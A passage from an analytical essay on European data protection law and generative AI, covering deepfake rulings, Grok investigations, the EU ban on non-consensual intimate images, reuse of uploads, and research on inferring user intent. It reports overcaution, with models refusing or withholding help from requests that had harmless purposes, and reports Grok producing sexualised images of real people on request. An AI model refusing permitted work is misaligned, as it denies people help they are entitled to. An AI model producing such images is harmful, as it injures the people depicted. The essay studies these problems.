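The appropriate-purposes test is harder to apply. Answering health questions is a legitimate service, but the regulator could say, as it did about image editing, that the legitimate service does not include guesses about identifiable people who have not agreed. Many users who upload a picture of a mole, however, are asking about their own. Refusing all these requests would make a chatbot much less useful, while an image editor loses far less by refusing to undress people, so the safer chatbot would not have "comparable benefits". The decision better supports a narrower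 safeguard, under which the chatbot gives only general information when the request is clearly about someone else, particularly if the provider knows that its users often ask about others.

A mocking edit, such as one that makes the colleague look drunk at the beach, is a weaker case. The colleague would not expect this either, and the regulator's guidelines generally require express consent for unexpected uses. Applied literally, that rule would let a politician veto any caricature of themselves made with a commercial image tool. The regulator did not have to address this problem, because few people would defend non-consensual sexualised deepfakes as political comment.

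The four factors give a more sensible result. An obvious joke would probably pass, because caricature is an ordinary use of an image editor, the picture may contain nothing sensitive, and a filter strict enough to stop cruel jokes would also stop affectionate ones. A realistic picture of the colleague stealing from a shop could fail, since it might end a career and viewers would have no reason to doubt it. For edits between these extremes, a provider could reduce the harm without refusing the request, for example by labelling the picture as generated and returning it privately instead of posting it under the colleague's photo.

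## European decisions on uploaded images and the bans that followed

Canada's regulator could ask directly whether the purpose behind Grok's image tool was appropriate. The GDPR has no such test, and European decisions on altered images have so far relied mainly on fairness and data protection by design. In one of them, purpose limitation was among the initial allegations but not among the findings.

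### The Italian order against ClothOff

ClothOff, the undressing app that Spain's authority investigated in 2024 before closing its file, is operated by AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd, a company in the British Virgin Islands. Liguori and Ciapparelli (2025) note in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* that the app also lets users change the pose of the person pictured or swap faces.

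Italy's Garante opened an investigation on 6 August 2025 and declared the processing unlawful on 1 October. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, the Garante relied on Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR (lawfulness, fairness and transparency), Article 5(2) (accountability) and Article 25 (data protection by design).

The Garante found three violations. The company had no effective measures to keep minors off the service or to stop users from uploading pictures of children. It also lacked proper technical and organisational measures for handling the data of the people depicted, including biometric data, which breached the principles of lawfulness, fairness and accountability. Finally, the "Fake" watermark on ClothOff's pictures was barely visible and easy to remove.

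The order immediately limited the processing of personal data for Italian users. Garante Privacy (2026) has since described it as a provisional limitation. If it protects only people who use the service in Italy, it does not prevent all of the harm, because someone in Spain could still upload a photo of a woman in Rome.

The Garante did not rely on purpose limitation, which would have added little. ClothOff offered to undress people in photos, so its purpose was specific and explicit. That purpose could fail the test only if it was illegitimate under some other rule, and the Garante applied one such rule, fairness, directly.

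The findings are less clear about the core of the service. The company could have fixed two of the three violations with age checks and a more visible watermark, and still kept generating nude images of adults without their consent. Only the second violation concerns those adults, and the Garante based it on missing safeguards. But such a service could not be fair without the depicted person's consent, whatever other safeguards it had.

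### A satirical deepfake of a newsreader

On 23 July 2026 the Garante decided a case with no sexual content, in which freedom of expression counted against the complaint. Enrico Mentana directs the news programme of the Italian channel La7. The satirical show *Striscia la Notizia*, published by the Mediaset company R.T.I., took footage of him in his own studio and used AI to dub it with a script by the show's writers. The La7 news logo stayed on screen. The show also posted the clips on its website and social media, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

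R.T.I. had paid La7 to license the footage rather than scraping it from the internet. It argued that it had labelled the clips in several places, that satire does not have to be true, and that AI had merely replaced a human impersonator. Mentana replied that La7 could license extracts from its programmes but could not authorise changes that harmed the people in them. He said that an impersonator imitates someone's traits but does not take and distort that person's actual image. Many viewers had asked him to account for things he had never said.

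The Garante accepted that the show was exercising freedom of expression. Italian law allows processing for this purpose without consent as long as it respects the rights, freedoms and dignity of the people concerned. But the Garante objected to how R.T.I. had made the clips. The invented statements referred to real news events and were not exaggerated enough to be an obvious joke, and the real studio made them more believable. The labels were not clear enough for an average or inattentive viewer, or someone who tuned in halfway through. The Garante treated the abuse Mentana received on social media as confirmation that the clips had misled people.

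In September 2025, the Garante's office opened proceedings alleging breaches of purpose limitation, data minimisation, fairness, legal basis and data protection by design. It eventually found violations only of lawfulness, fairness and transparency under Article 5, and of Article 25. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Data Protection Authority* reports the same two articles.

One likely reason is that purpose limitation works badly for satire. La7 filmed Mentana to present the news, and mocking him is hardly compatible with that purpose, but the same is true of most satire, which turns material against the purpose it was made for. Under the fairness principle, the Garante could accept the satirical aim and still object to the deception. A more absurd clip, or one labelled prominently throughout, might well have been acceptable.

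This reasoning also fits the Garante's earlier warning to users, in which it described deepfakes as a threat to "informational self-determination", a person's right to decide what others learn about them (Garante Privacy, 2026).

The Garante prohibited R.T.I. from processing Mentana's data in this way again, but let it keep the data for possible court proceedings. It also issued a formal warning but imposed no fine, because the legal question was new. R.T.I. had thirty days to appeal.

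R.T.I. chose the footage, altered it and broadcast the result, so nobody disputed that it was the controller. If a user asked a chatbot for a similar clip, those steps would be split between the user and the provider. The Garante held that controllers must consider, when designing the processing, how it may harm the person depicted, including through its effect on an audience. That holding would still be relevant to the provider, which could act on it by putting a clear, lasting label on realistic clips of real people, without having to work out whether the user intends satire or fraud.

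### The Irish and British investigations of Grok

Two regulators are examining Grok under the GDPR and its British counterpart. On 3 February, ICO (2026) announced formal investigations of X's Irish company and of xAI. It said it was concerned about whether the companies had processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and had built in suitable safeguards. It did not mention purpose limitation. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

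Two weeks later, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X's Irish company, for which it is the lead authority in the EU. The inquiry covers the creation of sexualised images with Grok and their publication on X. The Commission will examine compliance with Article 5, which contains all the principles, as well as Article 6 on legal bases, Article 25 on design and Article 35 on impact assessments. The inquiry therefore covers purpose limitation, although the Commission did not single it out.

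The Irish inquiry could be a good test of that principle. Many of the pictures that Grok edited were already on X. If X acted as controller when people posted them, it collected the pictures to show them to others and later offered them for editing. This looks like a new use of data the controller already held, so the compatibility test in Article 6(4) would apply, and the dispute over whether an upload is a new collection would not arise. The ICO could compare the original and new purposes in the same way under the amended British rule. X might say that its terms of service covered editing from the start, but few people who posted a holiday photo would have expected strangers to use a button beside it to make an image of them undressed.

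Neither regulator appears to have reached a decision by early December 2026. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British investigation was still under way on 8 October. The ICO had chosen xAI as one of eleven model developers for a supervision programme, but paused that work when it opened the investigation. The other ten have since changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so. In November, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, the Irish regulator asked X to stop training models on information about third parties that its Grok Bot agent had gathered. That request is separate from the issue of edited images.

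A British court may have to decide some of the same questions. On 3 June the Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI in the High Court for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok makes*, reports that users had prompted Grok to produce pictures of Asato in a bikini and an explicit video showing the lead-up to a sexual assault. Asato is seeking damages, a formal acknowledgement that this was unlawful and an order for xAI to comply with British law. The case could establish whether a provider is liable for images its users requested.

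Brazil's data protection authority took a softer approach in January 2026, when it, federal prosecutors and the national consumer protection agency jointly recommended that X prevent Grok from producing sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. In February, the European Data Protection Board joined authorities from many countries in a statement on AI-generated imagery. The statement covers both intimate and defamatory pictures of real people, and calls for safeguards, transparency and effective ways to have content removed. It creates no new obligations, but indicates that data protection authorities see the problem as wider than nudity.

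### The Amsterdam injunction

Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, concluded that regulators were acting too slowly. On 4 February 2026 it formally demanded that xAI and X end the editing function, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026). It then went to court and won an injunction seven weeks after the demand.

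On 26 March, Amsterdam's district court prohibited Grok and X from generating and distributing images of undressed people and child sexual abuse material (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026). The prohibition protects people who live in the Netherlands and also applies to images made or distributed there. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million for each of the three companies concerned, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026).

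The court issued the order in summary proceedings, which provide quick, provisional relief. The order is directed at X and xAI as the providers of Grok, as Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*. It applies regardless of what users intended. The Star's *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* (2026) quotes the order as covering images of people "partially or wholly stripped naked" without their explicit permission. To comply, the companies have to examine the picture and establish whether the person agreed, but they don't need to know why that person originally posted a photo.

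Offlimits (2026) argues that the order has worldwide effect because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. This is the winning side's interpretation, and the court did not explicitly order a worldwide ban. But Offlimits has a point in practice, because xAI would have to identify everyone in every uploaded photo to limit compliance to Dutch residents. That would itself be a serious intrusion, whereas refusing to undress anyone is simpler and requires less personal data.

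### The British offence and the EU ban

Lawmakers have also started to prohibit these images directly. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which also rewrote the purpose limitation rule, made it an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult, or to request one, without the adult's consent or a reasonable belief that the adult consents. The offence took effect in February 2026.

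The offence applies even to someone who makes a sexualised deepfake of a colleague at home and shows it to nobody, which may fall outside data protection law under the household exemption. But the offence mainly targets the person who makes or requests the picture, and it does not specify which safeguards a provider should build.

The EU targeted companies first, with a ban in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that amends the AI Act and is separate from the pending changes to the GDPR. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council and the European Parliament both added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) attributes the change to a scandal, angry regulators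 and a coalition of 57 members of the Parliament.

The resulting ban is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which was adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing that person's intimate parts or showing them in sexually explicit activity. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

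A provider breaks the ban by putting either of two kinds of system on the market. The first is a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material, such as ClothOff. The second is a system whose design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it and to correct misuse. Grok in December 2025 would probably have been the second kind.

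The ban also applies to deployers, but only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the prohibited material. *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) describes the ban as applying to users, which is too broad because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity. The ban therefore leaves much the same gap as the household exemption, and a private user who creates a fake nude image of a colleague remains a matter for national criminal law.

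Campaigners disagreed about the ban. AlgorithmWatch (2026) wanted it to cover only systems that facilitate such deepfakes without adequate safeguards, and worried about side effects on open-source AI. The final text partly addresses these concerns, since its preamble says that corrective measures must be reasonable given the system and how its developers released it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that lawmakers had rushed the bans and bypassed the AI Act's procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. It also pointed out that companies can still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

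The haste behind the new bans is understandable, but it has left providers with little guidance. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and do not cover the new bans.

### Bans compared with purpose limitation

A ban is easiest to apply when the prohibited result is visible in the output. A provider can look for nudity in a picture without knowing why the user wants it or why the colleague posted the original. But to write such a ban, lawmakers have to anticipate what people will do. The following table applies the EU ban and the GDPR to six requests about the colleague, assuming that the colleague has agreed to none of them and that the provider is a controller.

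| Request | EU ban | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Undress the colleague in the holiday photo | Covers the output | Unfair, and without a legal basis |
| Put the colleague in an ordinary bikini | Does not apply, because no intimate parts are visible | Probably unfair, because the colleague would not expect it |
| Brighten a nude photo the colleague once sent to a partner | Does not apply, because the edit exposes nothing more | Sensitive data, which needs explicit consent or another exception |
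| Make the colleague appear to admit to a theft | Does not apply | Unfair if viewers could believe it |
| Guess at the colleague's health from the photo | Does not apply | Health data, with the same need for an exception |
| Name the beach | Does not apply | Depends on who asks and why |

The exclusions in the second and third rows are deliberate. The preamble to the European Union's amending Regulation exempts realistic partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, along with virtual try-on apps and medical uses that meet certain conditions. It also exempts edits that only enhance an existing intimate picture, such as changes to its background or brightness. These limits protect plenty of harmless editing, but the bikini pictures in Asato's claim would fall outside the EU ban, even though they are part of the complaint under British data protection law. The Dutch injunction may be wider,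 because it refers to people "partially" stripped naked.

The third request shows most clearly what an output rule can miss. Suppose the colleague sent the nude to a partner years ago, and after they separate the partner uploads it and asks for better lighting. The picture is no more explicit than before, but the context has changed, because the colleague shared it with one trusted person and a company now has a copy. Purpose limitation and contextual integrity are both meant to address that kind of change. This is difficult for the provider because the same file could come from the colleague, who is entitled to improve their own picture.

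The greater certainty of a ban also has limits, because the EU's version still depends on the system's intended purpose and the deployer's purpose in using it. However, it avoids the harder comparison with the depicted person's purpose, and under the rule on foreseeable outcomes a provider cannot defend itself by declaring a harmless aim.

A general image editor also has to meet a standard rather than a fixed rule. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include cleaning training data, refusal training and filters. A provider could meet much of this standard by doing what Article 25 of the GDPR already requires. The ban adds a specific list of results to prevent and higher fines, of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

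A ban also leaves uncertainty about consent. A provider whose system is intended to make such images needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent. Providers of general chatbots will usually find it easier to refuse all realistic nudity of identifiable people, even when adults ask for pictures of themselves.

Purpose limitation could in theory cover all six requests, but the European decisions so far give little evidence that it does in practice. The decision that stopped the Mentana clips relied on fairness, and the order against ClothOff relied on fairness and design. Like purpose limitation, those principles can cover uses that nobody listed in advance, but they leave providers unsure where the boundary lies. They are also slow to enforce. Lawmakers drafted, adopted and began to apply the EU ban while the Irish regulator was still examining whether X had broken the existing rules.

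A provider that blocks only nudity may comply with the ban and still lose a case over an image of someone in a bikini. It might argue that lawmakers permitted the images they chose not to prohibit. R.T.I. made a similar point in the Mentana case, noting that the AI Act does not prohibit deepfakes as such and that its labelling duty did not yet apply, but the Garante applied the GDPR regardless. The amending Regulation supports that approach. It leaves the GDPR intact apart from specific provisions that allow some data processing, for instance to detect bias, and it preserves national remedies for violations of privacy, dignity and the right to one's image.

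## Reusing uploads for training, memory and advertising

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several global technology companies had abandoned plans to train AI models on private messages. The companies had intended to use material that their AI agents and other personalised tools extract from services such as email and direct messaging, but have now clearly committed not to (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). The Commission considers such training a serious intrusion on both users and non-users, and a breach of the GDPR.

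Restricting how a company reuses data it already holds is a familiar use of purpose limitation. The Commission did not cite the principle or any other specific provision, but its concern about third parties fits the principle well. A person who emails a friend is unlikely to know that the friend has connected an agent to the mailbox, let alone that the email could end up in a training dataset.

The companies promised less about sensitive data, such as health information. The Commission told them they may train on it only if they fully comply with the GDPR. Several have committed not to use it at all, and the Commission is still discussing the issue with the companies.

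The Commission named no company and gave no dates. Its statement covered only training and left open what an agent may read to answer a question, what it may remember and whether the company may use any of this for advertising. The Commission also did not define private communications. If a user uploads a screenshot of a family chat, the messages are private, but no agent extracted them from a messaging service. A company could argue that its promise does not cover the screenshot, although the Commission's objection to training on private communications seems broad enough to include it.

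Less than three weeks earlier, X had suspended a similar practice. According to a POLITICO report relayed by EconoTimes, X had trained models on information that its agent Grok Bot had gathered about other people, and the Commission called this a serious concern. Unlike the other companies, which changed a plan, X had already used the material. Suspending the practice keeps new data out of training but does not remove what a model has already learned.

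X had already faced the same regulator over training. In August 2024, it agreed to suspend using EU users' public posts from the previous three months to train Grok, after the regulator made an urgent application to the Irish High Court, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The Star's *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

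### Four further uses of one photo

Suppose a user uploads the colleague's holiday photo to a chatbot just to brighten it. The provider might later train a model on the photo, store details from it for use in other conversations, use it to select advertisements or check it for signs of abuse. The table shows how Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying FAQ treat each use under European law.

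| Further use | New purpose | Legal basis Google claims | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Improve Google's models and develop new services | Legitimate interests | Turn off the "Keep Activity" setting or use a temporary chat |
| Memory | Personalise later answers | Consent for the Memory feature, but legitimate interests for customising answers with past conversations | Turn Memory off, delete the chat or use a temporary chat |
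| Advertising | Select advertisements | None, since Google says it does not use Gemini chats for this | Wait for notice, which Google promises if this changes |
| Safety review | Detect abuse, fraud and security problems | Legitimate interests | Nothing, because this continues whatever the settings |

Google could argue that training is not a new use, because its notice lists improving and developing services among the purposes from the start. The compatibility test would then do little to limit training. But "develop new services" is hardly more precise than the purposes the Article 29 Working Party considered too vague, and Google would still need a legal basis for the training.

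Google's main legal basis for answering a user is its contract with that user. When a request involves data about others, such as when someone asks Gemini to summarise an email from a named contact, Google relies on legitimate interests. It then has to weigh the other person's interests separately for each purpose. If a user uploads a photo of a colleague, training on it is harder to defend than brightening it, because the colleague gains little from training and would not expect it.

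The colleague has far less control than the user. Google accepts objections from anyone with the relevant legal rights, but the colleague would first have to learn of the upload, and the user controls the settings in the table. Google also tells users to upload only content they have the rights and permissions for, which in practice leaves it to the user to protect the colleague.

### Training on uploads

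OpenAI may also train on the images and files that individuals give ChatGPT, depending on their settings. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that users can opt out, but that this only keeps new conversations out of training. If someone who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. A user who gives the brightened photo a thumbs up could therefore make it available for training, even after opting out.

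OpenAI reverses this default for business customers and does not train on their inputs or outputs unless the organisation opts in. A law firm employee who uploads a client's file through a personal account therefore gives up that protection, probably without the client's knowledge. Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response* notes that the British regulator treats a provider as a controller for any use of a customer's data to improve its own product, even when the customer benefits.

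Google's defaults also vary with the type of file. Google trains on uploaded photos if Keep Activity is on, but it trains on recordings from Gemini Live, its service for spoken and video conversations, only if the user separately agrees. The colleague would therefore be better protected in a live video than in a photo, although the difference has nothing to do with the colleague's interests.

The boundary is less clear when users connect their email and files to Gemini. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* states that the company does not train generative models directly on a Gmail inbox, but does train on summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini produces from relevant emails and files, after taking steps to reduce the personal information in them. The summary of a short or especially relevant email may be the email itself. Training on such material in the EU would be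 hard to reconcile with the Irish regulator's position. The feature is open only to eligible users, and the regulator has not said whether Google is one of the companies that made commitments.

In October 2023, Google promised that human reviewers would not see content from Gmail, Docs and Drive that users connected to Bard (now Gemini), and that it would not use this content for training. According to the German blog post *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* (2026), Google left this promise on the page but added a note in brackets below it on 16 October 2026. In the note, Google says that users can now connect these apps to other Google services, and that it may then use the data for training and, in limited circumstances, human review.

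Purpose limitation is well suited to a change like this. Google can't make data it collected under the old promise available for training merely by editing a web page. It would need to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one or obtain consent, and it made neither version of the promise to the people who sent the emails.

### Safety review and human readers

Of the four further uses, safety review is the easiest to justify as compatible with the colleague's interests. A provider that deletes every request immediately can't investigate someone who repeatedly tries to make sexualised deepfakes. It is also reasonable not to let users opt out of safety review, since those most likely to do so would include the people it is meant to catch.

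Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, as it does other chats when Keep Activity is off. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety. Neither company uses these chats for training, unless a user sends Google feedback.

"Safety" can also become a broad purpose. Google's examples include updating safety classifiers and model filters, which comes close to training, and research that improves its services. A narrower purpose would let Google keep a request for a deepfake long enough to investigate it and correct the filter that let it through, but would not justify keeping a harmless holiday photo for years.

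When human reviewers look at chats, whether for safety or to improve the service, Google keeps those chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. They may include an uploaded photo of a colleague. Before sending chats to outside reviewers, Google disconnects them from the user's account. This protects the user more than the colleague, whose face is still in the photo. It may also make the colleague's rights harder to exercise, because the user can no longer find or delete the copy. *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* makes a similar point about emails, which may themselves contain a name, an address and a customer number.

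### Advertising

Advertising has the weakest connection to the original task. Google's promise not to use Gemini chats for advertisements is fairly clear, but it does not cover all the data that results from a chat. If a user adds a product to a Google shopping cart through Gemini, Google saves the order data in Google Wallet and may use it for advertising, depending on the user's Wallet settings.

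OpenAI, which has advertising in ChatGPT, says that it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. This promise concerns disclosure. A company can use a conversation to select an advertisement without showing the conversation to the advertiser, but it has still used the data for a second purpose, which is what purpose limitation governs.

Meta went further, announcing in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts and advertisements they see, though not initially in the EU or the UK. It said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or sexual orientation to show people advertisements. Using a photo of a beach this way would affect the colleague only slightly, since only the user would see more advertisements for holidays. Using a relative's hospital letter is more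 worrying, because an advertisement for a treatment could reveal the illness to anyone looking at the user's screen.

Conversation data can also reach other companies through the code on a chatbot's website. In a 2026 study of nine chatbots by the Spanish research institute IMDEA Networks, all nine contacted at least one outside analytics or tracking service. MacTechNews' *Studie* reports that the researchers counted 124 outside domains belonging to 44 companies. Wannenmacher (2026) reports in *KI-Chatbots* that these services received conversation identifiers, chat titles and sometimes content, and that the researchers found particularly serious risks with Grok. A tracker may only measure how people use a site, so the figures do not show that advertisers read uploads. But a chat title such as "Summary of biopsy results" can reveal health information even if the tracker never receives the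 file.

### Enforcement in the data pipeline

Limits on these uses are easier to enforce than limits on what a model produces, mainly because they apply to a data pipeline. When the photo arrives, the provider's software can label it with the account type and the user's settings, store it where training programs have no access, and delete it after a fixed period. None of this depends on the model interpreting the picture or inferring why the user wants it brightened. The provider can apply one rule to millions of uploads, but it would have to judge each request separately to enforce a rule against identifying beaches for stalkers.

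A regulator can also check compliance with such a rule by asking which stores supplied data for a training run, comparing deletion records with the promised period, and looking for files that should have been deleted. OpenAI already logs all staff access to user content. It also keeps business data out of training by default, which shows that it can separate uploads by account.

Much of this supervision happens without a formal decision. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026), which covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launch. The process aims to build data protection into product design and identify serious risks before processing begins. The December commitments show the advantage of acting early, because a company can drop a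 planned training dataset far more easily than it can remove the data from a finished model.

The British regulator, the ICO, has used similar methods. According to its *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026), its work led to changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and it stopped some processing until organisations could meet their legal obligations. Stan reports that by October ten developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had introduced or promised clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. The ICO is monitoring whether the companies deliver. It believes that current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with British law, and has raised this with the government.

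Some limits are harder to implement, even in a pipeline. A company can exclude private messages by blocking everything from a connected mailbox. It can't exclude health data by source, because a diagnosis may appear in a spreadsheet, a photo or an ordinary question, so software has to recognise it and will sometimes fail. This may be one reason the Irish regulator has made less progress on sensitive data than on private messages. A screenshot of a chat creates the same difficulty, since it arrives as an ordinary image.

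### Memory

Memory is the hardest of the four because the second use happens at inference time. A user might upload their sister's hospital letter and ask for a translation. Months later, the user asks the assistant to plan a dinner for the sister, write her a birthday message and, after a quarrel, draft a letter disputing her share of their parents' house. The stored diagnosis and the user's settings are the same each time, but the diagnosis might be useful for the menu, would probably be out of place in the birthday message and could be used against her in the dispute.

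The user's consent doesn't resolve this, because it can't replace the sister's. When Memory is on, Google says that Gemini may use sensitive information from earlier chats to personalise its answers. With connected apps, Google also uses the data to create insights about users' relationships and the "people and things" in their world. Depending on the settings, it can infer from a photo library how the user is related to the people in the pictures, who have no setting of their own to prevent this.

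Providers can still set some limits in advance, such as letting stored facts expire, keeping one project's files out of another's conversations, or storing nothing sensitive about anyone but the user. The last rule would protect the sister, but it would also stop an assistant from storing a child's nut allergy, which most parents would want it to remember. OpenAI's temporary chats create no new memories, but users can choose whether these chats draw on existing ones. This is useful for someone uploading a hospital letter, if they think to open a temporary chat first.

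The system also has to decide which stored facts are relevant to a new request. According to *Der Nachtrag in Klammern*, Gemini answered a general question about a car's number plate in a January demonstration by searching the user's photos and email, though the user had not told it where to look. This is convenient, but it means the model partly decides what data is reused.

Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a guardrail for this situation. Gemini is meant to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as the user's health, but will discuss it if the user asks. That rule might keep the sister's diagnosis out of the birthday message. It would do little in the dispute over the house, because the user could just ask about the diagnosis. The rule suits users' own information, since they can decide when to raise it, but the sister takes no part in the conversation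 and can't make that choice.

A stricter system could store the original purpose with each fact, for example "translation for a relative", and release the diagnosis only for requests connected with the sister's care. It could then easily exclude the dispute over the house. The dinner would still require a judgement, because a menu that suits her illness is arguably a form of care, and the user may not have mentioned the illness in the request.

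## Whether a model can tell what a user wants the output for

A rule that releases the sister's diagnosis only for her care depends on the system identifying each request's purpose. Purpose can mean the output the user asks for, the reason the user gives, or what the user will actually do with the answer. The system has the request for the output, but it has a reason only if the user gives one, and it can almost never observe the eventual use.

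A provider can often judge a request by the requested output alone, without knowing what the user wants it for. If a user asks a chatbot to undress a colleague in a holiday photo, no reason would make that acceptable without the colleague's consent, so the provider does not need to know the user's reason. A request to brighten the photo is just as easy to judge, because even a malicious user would gain almost nothing from it.

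Naming the place where a photo was taken is different. Suppose a woman uploads the last photo her missing brother sent her and asks where he was. A man uploads a photo of a former partner who moved away to escape him and asks the same question. Both photos show someone on a balcony above a harbour. An exact answer might save the brother's life but put the former partner's in danger. Asking for a reason may not help, since the man can lie and say he is looking for his sister.

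Better models would not remove this difficulty. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) explains why using information theory. Many different intentions lead to the same words, and a model cannot recover the detail that would separate them if the user leaves it out. The model then assumes the user wants what an average user would want. Most people who ask where a photo was taken are probably just curious, so assuming curiosity is sensible, but it fails in the rare dangerous case.

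Other requests can also serve either harmless or harmful purposes. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) notes that one model may polish a scammer's phishing email and also draft a reply meant to waste a scammer's time. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) paired identical questions with harmless and malicious motives. One question, how to light a fire without matches, could come from a camper or from a criminal who wants to destroy evidence. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) compares the problem to dual-use research, where uncertainty about later uses has long complicated governance.

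### The evidence available to a system

A system can draw on the prompt, the file, the earlier conversation, the account's history and the setting where a company has deployed the model.

The prompt is the best evidence of the output a user wants. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that safety classifiers improve when their training includes written descriptions of what users are trying to do. The model is instructed to separate the literal content of a request from its underlying purpose. But it still infers that purpose from the text, so it has little evidence to use when a user says nothing about it. Kunievsky (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, examined whether a model's answers depend more on what users mean than on how they phrase it, which is a more basic ability. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones usually did better, though the gains were uneven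 and often modest.

An uploaded file can change the meaning of a harmless prompt. A screenshot of someone else's profile suggests that the user is not the person pictured, and a school uniform suggests a child. *SIA* (2025) describes a method in which a model infers the user's likely intent from the picture and text together before it answers. On a benchmark where harmless pictures and harmless questions combine to produce unsafe answers, the method raised a small Gemma model's share of safe responses from 28% to 62%.

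High scores on such benchmarks can be misleading, however. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined five public benchmarks and found that a simple classifier could exploit the image alone in every one. They then built 600 groups of cases that required both image and text. Each group combined a safe scene and a hazardous one with two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act on it. For example, describing spoiled food is harmless, but advice on serving it is not. A classifier that used only the image or only the text could pick out the unsafe case in at most half of the groups.

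Simple classifiers reading the internal states of two small open models picked it out in 96% and 93% of the groups, so the models had encoded the relevant information about both scene and request. Practical screening was much less reliable. On unfamiliar images from two of the existing benchmarks, the screens caught 10% to 56% of the hazardous cases and wrongly flagged 2% to 7% of the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues also use "intent" to mean only the action the user requests, so even a perfect score would not separate the worried sister from the stalker.

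Users can give reasons and corrections during a conversation. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) assigned a harmless purpose to each of 398 requests that looked harmful and simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. In their first replies, the models supplied 10.5–37.6% of the information needed for the harmless purpose. In conversations where the user explained that purpose, the range rose to 37.0–75.2%. Complaining about a refusal without explaining anything made the next reply less useful.

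Explanations also made harmful replies more common. The share of conversations containing one rose by 4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 56 for Qwen3-Next-80B, with the other models in between. Part of this increase may reflect conversation length, because each further reply is another chance for a harmful one. But for all 14 models, harm scores rose less when the simulated user did not explain. The simulated users were honest by design, so the results show how strongly models respond to claims about purpose but not whether they recognise false ones.

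An account's history can show repeated abuse. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) covers 50,041 public conversations on X from February and March 2026 in which Grok had produced an image. In 1,526 of them, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. Of the 839 users involved, the 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56% of these cases, and the nine most active for 20%. Blocking each user after their first case in the sample would have prevented about 45% of the cases, assuming that nobody opened a new account. The rest were first cases, so the sample contained no earlier case by the same user.

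The deployment setting can help more than any of these. If only vetted staff at a missing-persons charity can use a tool, a request to locate a photo is probably legitimate, but the provider of an open chatbot has no such assurance. A company can describe the setting in its system instructions, though this may not help the model tell which requests are legitimate. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models eight kinds of safety instruction and separately measured how well the models distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones and how willing they were to refuse in general. The instructions mainly changed the willingness to refuse. More explicit instructions produced more refusals, both right and wrong, without reliably improving the models' ability to distinguish the requests.

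Gupta and Tanwisuth's instructions gave the model priorities, such as refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, but no information about who its users were. Giving a model facts about its deployment might therefore help more than their results suggest. They also tested the three leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each.

### The Reuters test of Grok

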